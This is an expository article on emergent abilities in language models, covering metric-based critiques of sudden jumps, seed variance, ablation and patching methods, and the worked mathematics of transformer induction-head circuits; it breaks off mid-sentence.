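# Explaining emergent abilities in language models through circuits and mathematics

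## What emergent abilities are and what it takes to explain them from inside the model

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). Its behaviour depends on its weights, or parameters, which are millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts a little at a time. As developers built larger models, the average quality of the predictions improved smoothly and fairly predictably, but particular skills often did not. For example, small models could not add three-digit numbers, and neither could models several times larger, but an even larger model could. Researchers call such skills emergent abilities.

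*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual definition of an emergent ability as one that smaller models lack and larger models have. Nobody could therefore have predicted the ability by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. The idea goes back to the physicist Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different", on how a change of quantity in a system can change the kind of thing it does. Wei and colleagues measured size by the number of parameters and by training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used in training. On a graph of score against compute, the score for an emergent ability stays near the level of guessing for a long stretch and then climbs.

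Their cases fall into two kinds. Some are tasks that a model can do after seeing a few worked examples in the prompt. This is few-shot learning, a form of in-context learning, in which a model uses the contents of its prompt to get better at something without any change to its weights. The others are techniques that help large models but have no effect on small ones or harm them. The best known is chain of thought, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. In *137 emergent abilities of large language models*, Wei distinguishes the two by scope, since an emergent task concerns one dataset and an emergent prompting strategy is a general method. The table gives some of the thresholds that Wei and colleagues collected for models from OpenAI (GPT-3) and Google (LaMDA, FLAN, PaLM).

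| Ability | Kind | Model | Parameters | Training FLOPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding and subtracting 3-digit numbers | Few-shot task | GPT-3 | 13 billion | 2.3 × 10²² |
| Adding and subtracting 4- to 5-digit numbers | Few-shot task | GPT-3 | 175 billion | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Judging a word's meaning in context | Few-shot task | PaLM | 540 billion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ |
| Writing out steps for 8-digit addition, after extra training | Technique | LaMDA | 40 million | 8.9 × 10¹⁹ |
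| Following instructions, after extra training | Technique | FLAN | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |
| Chain of thought on mathematical word problems | Technique | LaMDA | 68 billion | 1.3 × 10²³ |

GPT-3 did no better than chance on the word-meaning test with a single example in the prompt, and its developers suspected that the architecture or the training objective was the cause. PaLM later passed the test with more scale and without the architectural changes they had suggested.

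These thresholds were never fixed properties of the abilities. Wei and colleagues themselves list 14 tasks on which a PaLM model with 62 billion parameters beat chance while GPT-3, at 175 billion, did not, and they suggest better training data as one reason. Since then the abilities have become routine. In 2022 a 57% score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, was a result worth announcing in Google Research's *Characterizing Emergent Phenomena in Large Language Models*. Developers now train reasoning models to work through many-step tasks by reinforcement learning, a development that *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) surveys. And although critics put some of the jumps down to the choice of metric, as the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) records, nobody doubts that the models can do these things. What remains open is how they do them and how the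 abilities arise. ("Emergent misalignment" is a different use of the word: it means broadly harmful behaviour that a model picks up from further training on a narrow set of bad examples.)

Wei and colleagues offered only intuitions about why abilities emerge. For instance, a task that needs *l* sequential steps might need a network whose depth grows with *l*, and a test of knowledge might need a model with enough parameters to store that knowledge. They left explaining "how and why" abilities emerge to future work.

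### The macro and the micro perspective

Zhou, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Mystery and Fascination of LLMs*, sorted the early attempts at an answer into two groups. Work from the macro perspective studies the model itself, either by taking apart its internal mechanism or by deriving mathematically what it computes. Work from the micro perspective varies what goes in and watches the score: the training data, the order of the examples in the prompt, whether those examples carry the right labels. The survey ties both to one expression:

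F(Y, M_Θ(D, Q))

Suppose the task is to label film reviews as positive or negative. D is the set of demonstrations, say four reviews with their labels, and Q is the query, a fifth review without a label. M is the language model and Θ denotes its weights, which stay frozen, so M_Θ(D, Q) is the model's answer after reading the examples and the query. Y is the correct label, and F is the metric that compares the answer with it, here accuracy. Zhou and colleagues count the ability as emergent once F passes a threshold chosen beforehand. Chain of thought fits the same expression because only D changes, with each example now including its reasoning as well as its answer.

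In these terms, macro research connects the value of F to the workings of M, and micro research connects it to features of D. The division is less clear than the formula suggests. The formula has no symbol for model size, so it describes having an ability rather than acquiring one with scale. Training data affect Θ, not D, yet the survey classifies studies of training data as micro research. One of these studies, on the number of distinct tasks in the training data, bears directly on what the model ends up computing. All twelve entries in the macro list concern in-context learning, and only one also covers chain of thought.

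*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022), which is on that list, uses "micro" and "macro" differently. Its micro perspective is few-shot performance on specific tasks. Its macro perspective is the overall loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the next token, and how that loss falls as the model reads further into a text. Both are ways of measuring in-context learning, not types of explanation. From here on, "macro" has the survey's meaning.

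### Inside a transformer

Nearly all of this research concerns the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. That vector starts off the residual stream, a running vector at each token position that every later part of the model reads from and adds to. The parts come in layers, each with a set of attention heads followed by a multilayer perceptron (MLP). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the effect of layer *k* on the stream as

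hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + aₖ + mₖ

where aₖ is the summed output of the layer's attention heads and mₖ the output of its MLP. Unrolled over *n* layers, this gives

hₙ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + … + (aₙ + mₙ)

The final vector is thus the original token vector plus everything that any part has written along the way. Researchers can take a model apart because of this sum, since each part's contribution is a separate term. (The equations leave out a rescaling step called layer normalisation, which for a given input amounts to little more than multiplying the terms by a common factor.)

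Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes a query at the current position and a key at each position it can read from. It scores how well the query matches each key, then uses the softmax function to convert the scores into weights that add up to one, called the head's attention pattern. The head then takes a third vector, the value, from each of those positions, sums the values according to the weights, and adds the result to the residual stream. An MLP works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector at that position by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Barez and colleagues describe attention as mostly routing information, and MLPs as mostly transforming it and retrieving facts.

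At the end, the model converts the last vector into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and turns the logits into probabilities. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the token that actually came next. It is about 0.7 if that probability was one in two, and about 4.6 if it was one in a hundred. Training changes the weights to lower the average loss. Researchers save copies of the weights during training, called checkpoints, and can look through them for the moment when an ability, or the machinery behind it, first appears.

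A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out one identifiable computation. The field that searches for circuits is called mechanistic interpretability.

### Ablation and activation patching

Researchers intervene on a model to test whether an attention head matters, because seeing the head activate on some input is not enough to establish this. In ablation, they remove or neutralise a part of the model and see what the model loses. They have to replace the part's output with something, and the choice affects the result. Some projects have used zeros and others the part's average output. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, prefer the part's output on a different input, arguing that zeros and averages push the model into states it would never reach by itself.

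Ablation can also show that a component matters without showing what it does. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use the prompt "The Colosseum is in", which a model should complete with "Rome". The model represents several facts at once: that the text is English, that it states a location, and that the landmark is the Colosseum. Ablating a component that handles any of these facts will hurt the answer, so the damage doesn't show which fact the component handles.

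Activation patching narrows this down by copying internal values from one run into another. The researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves its internal values, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt while overwriting one part with the saved value. If the answer shifts from Rome towards Paris, that part carries information about the landmark. This pair of prompts does not reveal the parts that handle English or geography in general, because the model uses them equally for both. Finding those parts requires a different pair.

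The direction of copying determines what the experiment tests. The clean prompt produces the behaviour, and the corrupted prompt is an altered version of it. Copying corrupted values into a clean run (noising) tests whether a part is necessary to keep the behaviour, while copying clean values into a corrupted run (denoising) tests whether it is sufficient to restore it. Heimersheim and Nanda show with a toy case that the two tests can give different results. In this case, C depends on A and B. If C needs both, noising either one breaks the behaviour, but denoising only one doesn't restore it because the other is still corrupted. If either is enough for C, denoising either one restores the behaviour, but noising only one doesn't break it. *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) therefore recommends running both tests.

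Patching and ablation can also give different results. A theorem in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) covers an idealised model in which patching any one of several parts flips a decision, but ablating any one of them does not. Suppose the model favours an answer by a margin of 1, and two parts contribute 0.5 each. Ablating either part leaves a margin of 0.5, so the answer stands, and someone who ran only these ablations would conclude that neither part is needed. But patching one part so that it contributes −1 changes the margin to −0.5, which flips the answer.

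Real models have redundancy of this sort. When researchers ablated certain heads in GPT-2 Small, an early model from OpenAI, other heads compensated for much of the loss. In one set of experiments that Heimersheim and Nanda cite, this compensation restored about 70% of the lost effect. A part can therefore look far less important than it is when it is ablated. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) concludes that a part's importance depends on what else is still in the model, and its method is to remove the main circuit and see which weak parts then start to matter.

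Whether those other parts really "take over" is now disputed. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) varied the signal gradually instead of simply deleting it. In four models that judged statements true or false, they found one or two neurons that carried more than half of the verdict, then reduced the signal in those neurons to zero and reversed it. Of 81 downstream components, 68 responded roughly linearly. Most of the 68 were counterweights, which oppose the main neurons and do so less as the signal weakens. On this account, no backup switches on, because the opposition was already present in the intact model and ablation reduces it. The 81 components were ones whose weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsity, so the proportion of counterweights may not hold elsewhere, but the linear response is hard to reconcile with a backup that activates only when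 needed.

All such experiments have further limits. A result may not hold for prompts that weren't tested. It also depends on the score used. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started, so they trust differences between logits most. Most methods trace the choice of a single token, whereas a chain of thought runs to hundreds. The evidence also gets weaker as models grow. Induction heads continue a pattern by copying what followed the current token earlier in the text. Olsson and colleagues rated their evidence that these heads account for most in-context learning as strong and causal in small models without MLPs, but only correlational in large models.

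### Three separate questions

The question of how an ability works combines questions that need different evidence. One is what computation the trained model performs. Ablation and patching provide direct evidence about this. Mathematical theory also helps, by working out which known procedure, such as a regression or a Bayesian update, would produce the same answers. Such a theory holds under its own assumptions, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) records what each theory controls, what it assumes, and what it leaves out. Theories of in-context learning leave out a lot. Zhou and colleagues object that the regression studies rely on simplified architectures and synthetic data, and may not carry over to real use.

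To explain why training finds that computation, researchers have to intervene in training itself, by changing the data or the architecture, and see whether the ability arrives earlier, later or not at all. A proof that a transformer could carry out a procedure does not establish whether training would ever produce it, and no experiment on a finished model can settle the question. As Barez and colleagues point out, ablating a head in the final model shows that the model needs the head at that checkpoint, but not that the ability developed because the head formed.

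A complete account of the finished circuit might not explain why an ability appears suddenly. An abrupt change can appear across a family of models of increasing size, as in Wei and colleagues' graphs, or across the checkpoints of a single training run, and an explanation of one may not explain the other. A jump in the score also doesn't imply a jump inside the model. Barez and colleagues describe cases in which the mechanism builds up gradually and the behaviour changes only once the mechanism is nearly complete, and others in which many attention heads each change slowly while their combined effect looks abrupt.

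## Whether sudden jumps are real or come from the measurement

A sudden jump in scores may come from the model or from the way researchers score it. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argues that scoring accounts for many of the published cases. In this view, a model's predictions improve smoothly with size, and certain metrics make the improvement look sudden.

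### The arithmetic of exact match

Their argument starts from the loss, which falls roughly as a power of the number of parameters *N*:

L(N) = (N/c)^α, with α negative

Since the loss L is a negative logarithm, the chance of getting a token right is p = e^(−L). Suppose the answer to a sum has five tokens and the metric is exact match, which gives a point only if all five are right. If the tokens are independent, the chance of a point is p⁵. They aren't quite independent, but the resulting curve looks much like the published ones. Token edit distance instead counts the tokens that would have to change, which is about 5(1 − p).

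| Loss per token | Chance p of one correct token | All five correct (p⁵) | Expected wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | 0.30 | 0.2% | 3.5 |
| 0.69 | 0.50 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.22 | 0.80 | 33% | 1 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 77% | 0.25 |

Between the first two rows, the model gets one more token right on average, and its exact-match score barely moves. Between the second and third rows, it gets another one and a half tokens right, and the score rises by 30 points, although the model itself doesn't change abruptly at p = 0.5.

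Ordinary testing makes the effect sharper. A model in the first row would most likely score zero on a test of 100 questions and so look completely unable to do the task. OpenAI also offered only four sizes of GPT-3 at the time, and the largest was 26 times as big as the next, so any gradual change between those two would look like one step.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested the argument on GPT-3 with two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Exact match rose abruptly when the answer had four or five digits, but the same outputs improved smoothly when rescored by token edit distance. With a larger test set, even the smallest model beat chance on exact match, and accuracy fell roughly geometrically with answer length, as the formula predicts.

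They could not query most of the other models, so they reanalysed published results from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks. At most 5 of its 39 preferred metrics showed a possible jump. More than 92% of the emergent abilities in Wei's hand-compiled list appeared under just two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice grade that gives 1 if the right option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise. Outputs were available for Google's LaMDA models, and the jumps there vanished when the researchers replaced the multiple-choice grade with the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities. They also warned that the many combinations of tasks, metrics and model families produce tens of thousands of curves, some of which may jump by chance.

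Finally, they deliberately created jumps in image models, where they knew of no reports of abrupt abilities. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers instead counted only the images with an error below a chosen cutoff, the ability seemed to appear suddenly. Networks that recognize handwritten digits or characters showed the same apparent jump when they scored a point only for getting a whole set of answers right.

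These image experiments prove that a metric can create a jump, but not that one did so in every language task. The 2023 paper itself says it does not rule out emergent abilities in language models. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) notes that the metric people care about is often discontinuous. A sum with one wrong digit is wrong, for example, so the jump is real for users. But the GPT-3 arithmetic results remove most of the reason to expect a sudden change inside the model.

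### Jumps that remain under continuous metrics

Multiple-choice tests need a separate explanation because the model makes one choice per question, so the score doesn't depend on a long product of probabilities. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, traced the score back to the raw probabilities for five model families and twelve benchmarks. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute for about 90% of questions. Dividing the right answer's probability by the total for all the listed options reduced this share to 40%. Converting the result to right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

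Multiple-choice scores are hard to predict because they depend on how much probability the model gives each wrong option. Suppose a model gives the right one of four options a probability of 0.4. If the other three get 0.2 each, the model answers correctly, but if one of them gets 0.6, it answers wrongly. These differences do not cancel out over many questions. The Brier score, a continuous metric, also depends on the wrong options, and using it did not restore the lost predictability. So switching to a continuous metric, the remedy proposed in 2023, does not always make scores predictable. However, this result does not show that scores jump, because a score can have a noisy relationship with compute without jumping.

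*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Du, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) gives more direct evidence for a real change. The researchers trained more than 30 models from scratch on the same mixture of English and Chinese text, with the same architecture and tokenizer, and tested them on twelve datasets. They trained three of the models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, on between 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens and tested checkpoints along the way. When they plotted scores against training loss instead of size, the points for all three models fell on one curve. On eight datasets the score improved from the start. On the other four it stayed at the level of guessing until the loss reached about 2.2, then began to climb. These four were MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), its Chinese counterpart C-Eval, and GSM8K in both languages.

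For MMLU and C-Eval, Du and colleagues repeated the analysis with the probability of the correct answer and found the same turning point. The Brier score, where lower is better, improved even before the threshold, but it can improve without any knowledge of the subject. On a four-option test, a model that always gives option A a probability of 100% averages 1.5, while one that gives each option 25% scores 0.75. Before the threshold, the models did no better than 0.75, so their early progress amounted to becoming less confident in bad guesses. A smooth Brier curve can therefore hide a real threshold, although exact match can also create an artificial one.

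Du and colleagues proposed a new definition on this basis: an ability is emergent if models with higher loss lack it and models with lower loss have it. This replaces size with loss in the definition from Wei and colleagues, and it helps explain why the parameter count at which abilities appeared kept changing. Larger models reach lower loss, but so do models trained on more data, and a small model with enough data can reach a loss that a larger, undertrained one does not. The loss threshold of 2.2 is meaningful only for these models, though, since loss depends on the tokenizer and the text. After the change of metric, scores still stayed flat over a long range and then began to rise, but the rise was gradual.

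Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, suggest that even the flat stretch before a jump may be an average of opposite trends. They tested 56 models and sorted MMLU's 14,042 questions into ten groups by how hard they were for the models below the threshold. They scored answers with a version of the Brier score that ignores how a model divides its probability among the wrong options. On the hardest questions, performance got worse with scale before it got better. On the easiest questions, it rose, dipped, and then rose again from roughly the point where overall accuracy began to rise sharply. Before that point, the two trends roughly cancelled out.

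One of the hard questions, about where heat "doesn't flow" according to the second law of thermodynamics, shows how a bigger model can do worse. On average, smaller models assigned a probability of 0.18 to the correct answer, "cold to hot without external energy", and 0.29 to "hot to cold without external energy", which would be right without the "doesn't". A model that has learned some physics but overlooks the negation will do worse than one that guesses.

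Wu and Lo used the two trends to forecast accuracy beyond the threshold. They fitted one curve to the easy questions and another to the hard ones, then averaged the two. On MMLU this predicted the rise, while a standard S-shaped curve fitted to overall accuracy did not. However, they chose the curve shapes with the pattern already in mind and located the threshold by eye. They found the pattern in six multiple-choice tasks and do not claim that it holds for all emergent abilities. Their explanation also does not account for the sharp upward turn that remained in the overall score on MMLU and an arithmetic task under the continuous metric.

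### Identical models with different seeds

Graphs of emergent abilities usually show one training run at each model size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained 200 models at each size on their main task, addition. Models of the same size differed only in their seed, which sets the random starting weights and data order. Each number had its digits in reverse order, with hints marking their positions. The models trained on numbers of up to 35 digits and were then tested on adding 40-digit numbers.

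At many sizes the results were bimodal, with some runs able to add the longer numbers, others failing, and few landing in between. As the models grew, the proportion of successful runs and the average score rose gradually, but the most common outcome switched abruptly from failure to success. Suppose that 20% of runs succeed at one size, 50% at the next and 80% at the largest. The average rises smoothly, but no single run looks like the average, and someone who trains one model per size will probably see a jump. The size at which it appears depends partly on luck. In the experiment, some seeds produced a curve close to a straight line.

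Zhao and colleagues also measured the loss on the worst token in each answer, which has no threshold, and the runs still formed two clusters, so exact match did not produce the split. This counts against the view that better metrics will smooth out every jump. It also counts against the idea that an ability appears at one fixed model size, because some small models had it and some larger ones didn't.

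However, no run succeeded with fewer than three layers or with fewer than two attention heads per layer, and larger models were needed before most runs succeeded. On a similar counting task, single-layer models were nearly perfect at the lengths they had trained on but never handled longer sequences, no matter how wide they were. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval problem that a transformer cannot solve at a given difficulty without a minimum number of layers, and offers this as a counterexample to the mirage argument. On such tasks, a model that is too small lacks the ability whichever metric is used.

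Training a large language model 80 times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues approximated it. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small model from Alibaba, reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values, and trained it further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions, 80 times for each mixture. With 5% MMLU questions, most runs scored close to zero. With 10%, they split into a group near zero and a group at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. With more than 20%, every run scored around 25% or better. A version of the model three times larger had no runs near zero at 10%. The runs near zero had not learned to answer in the required format, so the split mostly reflects whether the models gave valid answers, not whether those answers were correct.

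A grammar task gives a clearer case of competing solutions. Small transformers had to turn statements into questions, and the training examples fitted two rules: move the main auxiliary verb to the front, or move whichever auxiliary comes first. The rules produce different questions from sentences such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move". Most six-layer models scored 100% on these sentences, but some scored 0% because they consistently applied the wrong rule. Three-layer models clustered around 70%, and few followed either rule reliably.

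### Forecasting a jump by fine-tuning smaller models

If a small model scores no better than guessing, its score can't be used to predict how a larger one will perform. Snell and colleagues got some information from such small models by fine-tuning them, that is, training them further on examples of a single task. They fine-tuned checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, an open model series with 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters, and compared the results with few-shot prompting. The fine-tuned models' scores also stayed near the level of guessing before rising, but the improvement began at a higher loss, that is, in weaker models. With more fine-tuning data, it began in still weaker ones.

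They described each curve by a flat line that turns into a slope at a loss *E*, and modelled how *E* shifts with the number *D* of fine-tuning examples:

E(D) = k (log D)^a + C

Snell and colleagues fitted *k*, *a* and *C* to the fine-tuned models, then set *D* to the small number of examples in a few-shot prompt to predict the bend without fine-tuning. Using only 3-billion-parameter checkpoints that scored at or near chance, they predicted the bend on four benchmarks to within 0.1 units of loss, and checked the predictions against larger models. They could predict it up to 4.3 times ahead in training compute on MMLU, 3.9 times on GSM8K, 2.3 times on CoLA (a test of grammatical judgement) and 1.9 times on CommonsenseQA. OpenAI had forecast scores 1,000 times ahead, but on tasks where models were already improving. Snell and colleagues also predicted that Meta's LLaMA 2 would begin to solve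 the programming problems in the APPS benchmark at about 325 billion parameters, but they could not check this because the largest LLaMA 2 has 70 billion.

The forecasts show that models on the flat stretch differ in ways the few-shot score does not capture. Snell and colleagues do not know why fine-tuning moves the bend. Fine-tuning might speed up a change inside the model, or it might bring out an ability the model already has but a prompt fails to trigger.

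### What is left for a mechanism to explain

When long answers are scored by exact match, a mechanism has to explain why each token becomes more likely to be right, and that improvement may be gradual. A circuit for addition could therefore have formed gradually and still fit the GPT-3 results. On MMLU, the bend in the probability of the correct answer still needs an explanation. The same explanation may hold across model sizes and stages of training, since Du and colleagues' results for both fall on one curve when plotted against loss.

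To explain the results across seeds, we need to know why two models with the same architecture and data end up with different solutions, and why the better solution becomes more likely with size. Comparing seeds also allows a cleaner experiment than comparing large models with small ones, which differ in many ways, any of which might be mistaken for the cause of an ability. If a circuit is present in the successful runs and missing from the failed runs of the same size, size cannot explain the difference.

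A mechanism must also account for when an ability appears. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that several continuous measures, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time, and takes this as evidence of a real reorganisation in the model. Because the measures changed together, the jump is unlikely to be a quirk of one metric, but this does not show which part of the model changed. Possible explanations include attention patterns that form at the moment of a jump and skills that models learn in discrete units. To test these explanations, researchers have to find the parts of the model that carry out an ability and track them through training.

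## How a transformer is taken apart into circuits

The parts of a model that carry out an ability are easiest to find when the model is small enough to examine in full. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) therefore studied transformers with zero, one or two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. The two-layer models could continue a sequence of random tokens that had appeared once before in the prompt, while the one-layer models could copy only in a cruder way. The weights show how the two-layer models do this and why one layer isn't enough.

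### Where a head attends and what it copies

The heads in a layer add their outputs to the residual stream separately, so it is enough to describe one head. Write xⱼ for the residual stream vector at position *j*. A head has four weight matrices. W_Q, W_K and W_V produce its queries, keys and values, and W_O turns the result into a vector that fits the residual stream. The score for attending from position *i* to position *j* is the product of the query at *i* and the key at *j*:

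sᵢⱼ = (W_Q xᵢ)ᵀ (W_K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) xⱼ

The softmax function turns these scores into the attention weights Aᵢⱼ. (Most models first divide the scores by a constant.) The head then adds this vector to the stream at position *i*:

Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (W_O W_V) xⱼ

An attention head's four weight matrices appear only in pairs, so two products describe the head. The query-key matrix, W_QK = W_Qᵀ W_K, determines where the head attends. The output-value matrix, W_OV = W_O W_V, determines what it copies from there and what it writes.

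Researchers can study the two separately. Elhage and colleagues suggest imagining two runs of the model, one to record all the attention patterns and another with those patterns held fixed. In the second run the logits are a linear function of the input tokens, because the softmax was the only nonlinear step. (This ignores layer normalisation, as their equations do.)

The same linearity lets researchers measure the connection between two distant parts. Multiplying the matrix that one part uses to write to the stream by the matrix that a later part uses to read from it gives the "virtual weights" between them. In these models the stream had 768 dimensions and each head worked with only 64, so two heads could use different parts of the stream without affecting each other.

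### Models with no layers and with one layer

Let tᵢ stand for the token at position *i*, written as a list with a 1 in that token's place and 0 everywhere else. The embedding matrix W_E turns it into a vector, and the unembedding matrix W_U turns the final vector into logits. With no layers in between, the model is a single product:

logits at position *i* = (W_U W_E) tᵢ

This model has access only to the current token, so the best it can do is learn how often one token follows another (bigram statistics). For example, "Obama" often follows "Barack". Larger models still contain this direct path, which tends to supply word pairs that general grammar rules don't cover.

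One layer of attention adds a term for each head:

logits at position *i* = (W_U W_E) tᵢ + Σ over heads Σⱼ Aᵢⱼ (W_U W_OV W_E) tⱼ

The scores behind Aᵢⱼ are now tᵢᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_QK W_E) tⱼ. Each bracketed product that involves a head is a table with one row and one column for every token in the vocabulary. The query-key table gives the score for attending from one token to another, and the output-value table gives the effect of an attended token on each possible next token. Together they describe patterns of the form "source … current → next", which Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams. One they found in the weights is "Israel … K → nes", where "K" and "nes" begin "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament.

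The tables also explain a mistake whose cause would be hard to guess from the model's outputs alone. Suppose a head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". What it writes after attending to "keep" doesn't depend on whether the current token is "in" or "at", so it must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in their one-layer models.

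With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, each table has about 2.5 billion entries. "A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" compares understanding the model to having all the weights of a giant linear regression. The algorithm is no longer mysterious, but nobody can keep all the details in their head.

### Testing whether a head copies

Most heads in the one-layer models used much of their capacity for copying, meaning that attending to a token raised the probability of that same token. Some could also copy names that the tokenizer splits when no space precedes them. For example, " Ralph" with a space in front is one token, but without the space it becomes "R" and "alph". These heads attended from "R" back to " Ralph" and raised the probability of "alph".

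Elhage and colleagues used eigenvalues to detect copying without reading the billions of entries in a head's output-value table, M = W_U W_OV W_E. An eigenvector *v* of M is a weighted mixture of tokens that M only rescales, so M*v* = λ*v*, where λ is the eigenvalue. If λ is positive, attending to that mixture raises the logits of the same mixture, which is what copying means.

In a vocabulary of two tokens, a head that raises the attended token's logit by 2 has a table with rows (2, 0) and (0, 2), and both eigenvalues are 2. A head that raises the other token's logit instead has rows (0, 2) and (2, 0), with eigenvalues 2 and −2. Dividing the sum of the eigenvalues by the sum of their absolute values gives 1 for the first head and 0 for the second. A random table also gives a ratio near 0, because it has about as many positive eigenvalues as negative ones. In one of the one-layer models,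 10 of the 12 heads were clearly copying by this test, and inspecting the weights by hand gave the same result.

But the test can fail. The table with rows (4, −3) and (2, −1) has positive eigenvalues, 1 and 2, yet attending to the second token lowers that token's own logit by 1. Elhage and colleagues therefore treat positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying on average, not proof.

### Two layers and head composition

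In a two-layer model, the second-layer heads read from a residual stream that the first-layer heads have already written to. A second-layer head can use a first-layer head's output to form its queries, keys or values, which is called Q-, K- or V-composition respectively.

In V-composition, a later head moves information that an earlier head has already moved. If each head copies information forward by one token, the pair moves it by two. The pair behaves like an extra head with the attention pattern A⁽²⁾A⁽¹⁾ and the output-value matrix W_OV⁽²⁾W_OV⁽¹⁾, where the superscripts give the layer. Q- and K-composition instead change where the second head attends, so its attention can depend on a token's context as well as on the token itself.

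Multiplying out a two-layer model with 12 heads per layer gives 169 paths from tokens to logits: one direct path, 24 through a single head and 144 through a pair. To see which heads really work together, Elhage and colleagues measured the size of the product of their matrices relative to the sizes of the matrices themselves. For K-composition the measure is

‖W_QK⁽²⁾ W_OV⁽¹⁾‖ / (‖W_QK⁽²⁾‖ ‖W_OV⁽¹⁾‖)

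where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. They then subtracted the value expected for random matrices. In the model they examined most closely, the chart showed only K-composition, between several second-layer heads and one first-layer head that attended mainly to the previous token.

The code behind this chart turned out to have a bug. The corrected version still shows K-composition with the previous-token head, but it also shows more connections. For example, two of the second-layer heads also relied on a head that attended to the last several tokens, so the real circuit is more complicated than the minimal one below. An ablation tested V-composition by removing all paths through pairs of heads while holding the attention patterns fixed, and the loss changed little.

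### The induction circuit worked by hand

The composed heads in the second layer were induction heads. In the sequence A B C A B, the current token, B at position 5, occurred earlier at position 2, and C followed it. To predict that C comes next, the model has to find position 3.

At every position, the previous-token head attends one step back and writes the identity of the previous token into a part of the residual stream that the induction head uses to compute its keys. At position 5, the induction head then forms a query from the current token, B.

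| Position | Token | What the previous-token head has written there | Match with the query B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | No earlier token to record | No |
| 2 | B | "The token before this was A" | No |
| 3 | C | "The token before this was B" | Yes |
| 4 | A | "The token before this was C" | No |
| 5 | B | "The token before this was A" | No |

The query for B matches position 3, where the key records B, and not the B at position 2, where the key records A. If the match scores 5 and every other position scores 0, the softmax gives position 3 a weight of e⁵/(e⁵ + 4), or about 97%. The head's output-value matrix copies the token there, C, into the stream at position 5, and the unembedding turns this into a higher logit for C. The same procedure predicts B after the second A, one step earlier.

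In the equations, the relevant part of the score is

tᵢᵀ (W_Eᵀ W_QK⁽²⁾ W_OV⁽¹⁾ W_E) tⱼ₋₁

The subscript *j*−1 comes from the previous-token head, so the score for attending to position *j* depends on the token just before it. If the bracketed table has large positive entries on its diagonal, the score is high whenever that token matches the current one.

A single layer can't do this. The key at position 3 would depend only on the token C and its position, not on the B before it. A one-layer head can learn to attend from B to C if C often follows B in the training text, but this doesn't help with a pair that never appeared there. The induction circuit works for any A and B because it compares tokens within the prompt and doesn't depend on which tokens usually go together. The ability therefore has a structural threshold, at least in attention-only models of this kind, because it requires one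 head to act on the output of another.

Elhage and colleagues tested the explanation in two ways. First, they fed the model a random sequence of tokens repeated three times, where ordinary word statistics are useless, and the heads still attended to the token after the earlier match. Second, they applied the eigenvalue test to both halves of the mechanism. The output-value table should copy, and the table in the score above should match equal tokens, so both should have mostly positive eigenvalues. This was true of all the induction heads. The researchers had picked out these heads for their strong K-composition, so they considered whether the test was circular, but strong composition could just as well have come with negative eigenvalues.

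The attention pattern of the previous-token head does not reveal this role. It shows only that the head attends one step back, so someone who looked at nothing else might conclude that the head helps to predict common word pairs. Some models may produce the same behaviour in another way. If a model stores each token's position in the residual stream, its heads can use the positions as addresses and calculate where to attend next.

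### Finding induction heads by their behaviour

Reading the circuit off the weights is much harder in larger models with MLPs, so Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by what it does on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head must attend to the token that followed the previous occurrence of the current token, which is called prefix matching, and it must raise the logit of the token it attends to. They use random tokens because a simple copying head might otherwise pass the test by attending to any earlier token that is a plausible next token.

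The prefix-matching score is the average attention that a head gives to the correct place. For a sequence of *n* random tokens shown twice, this is

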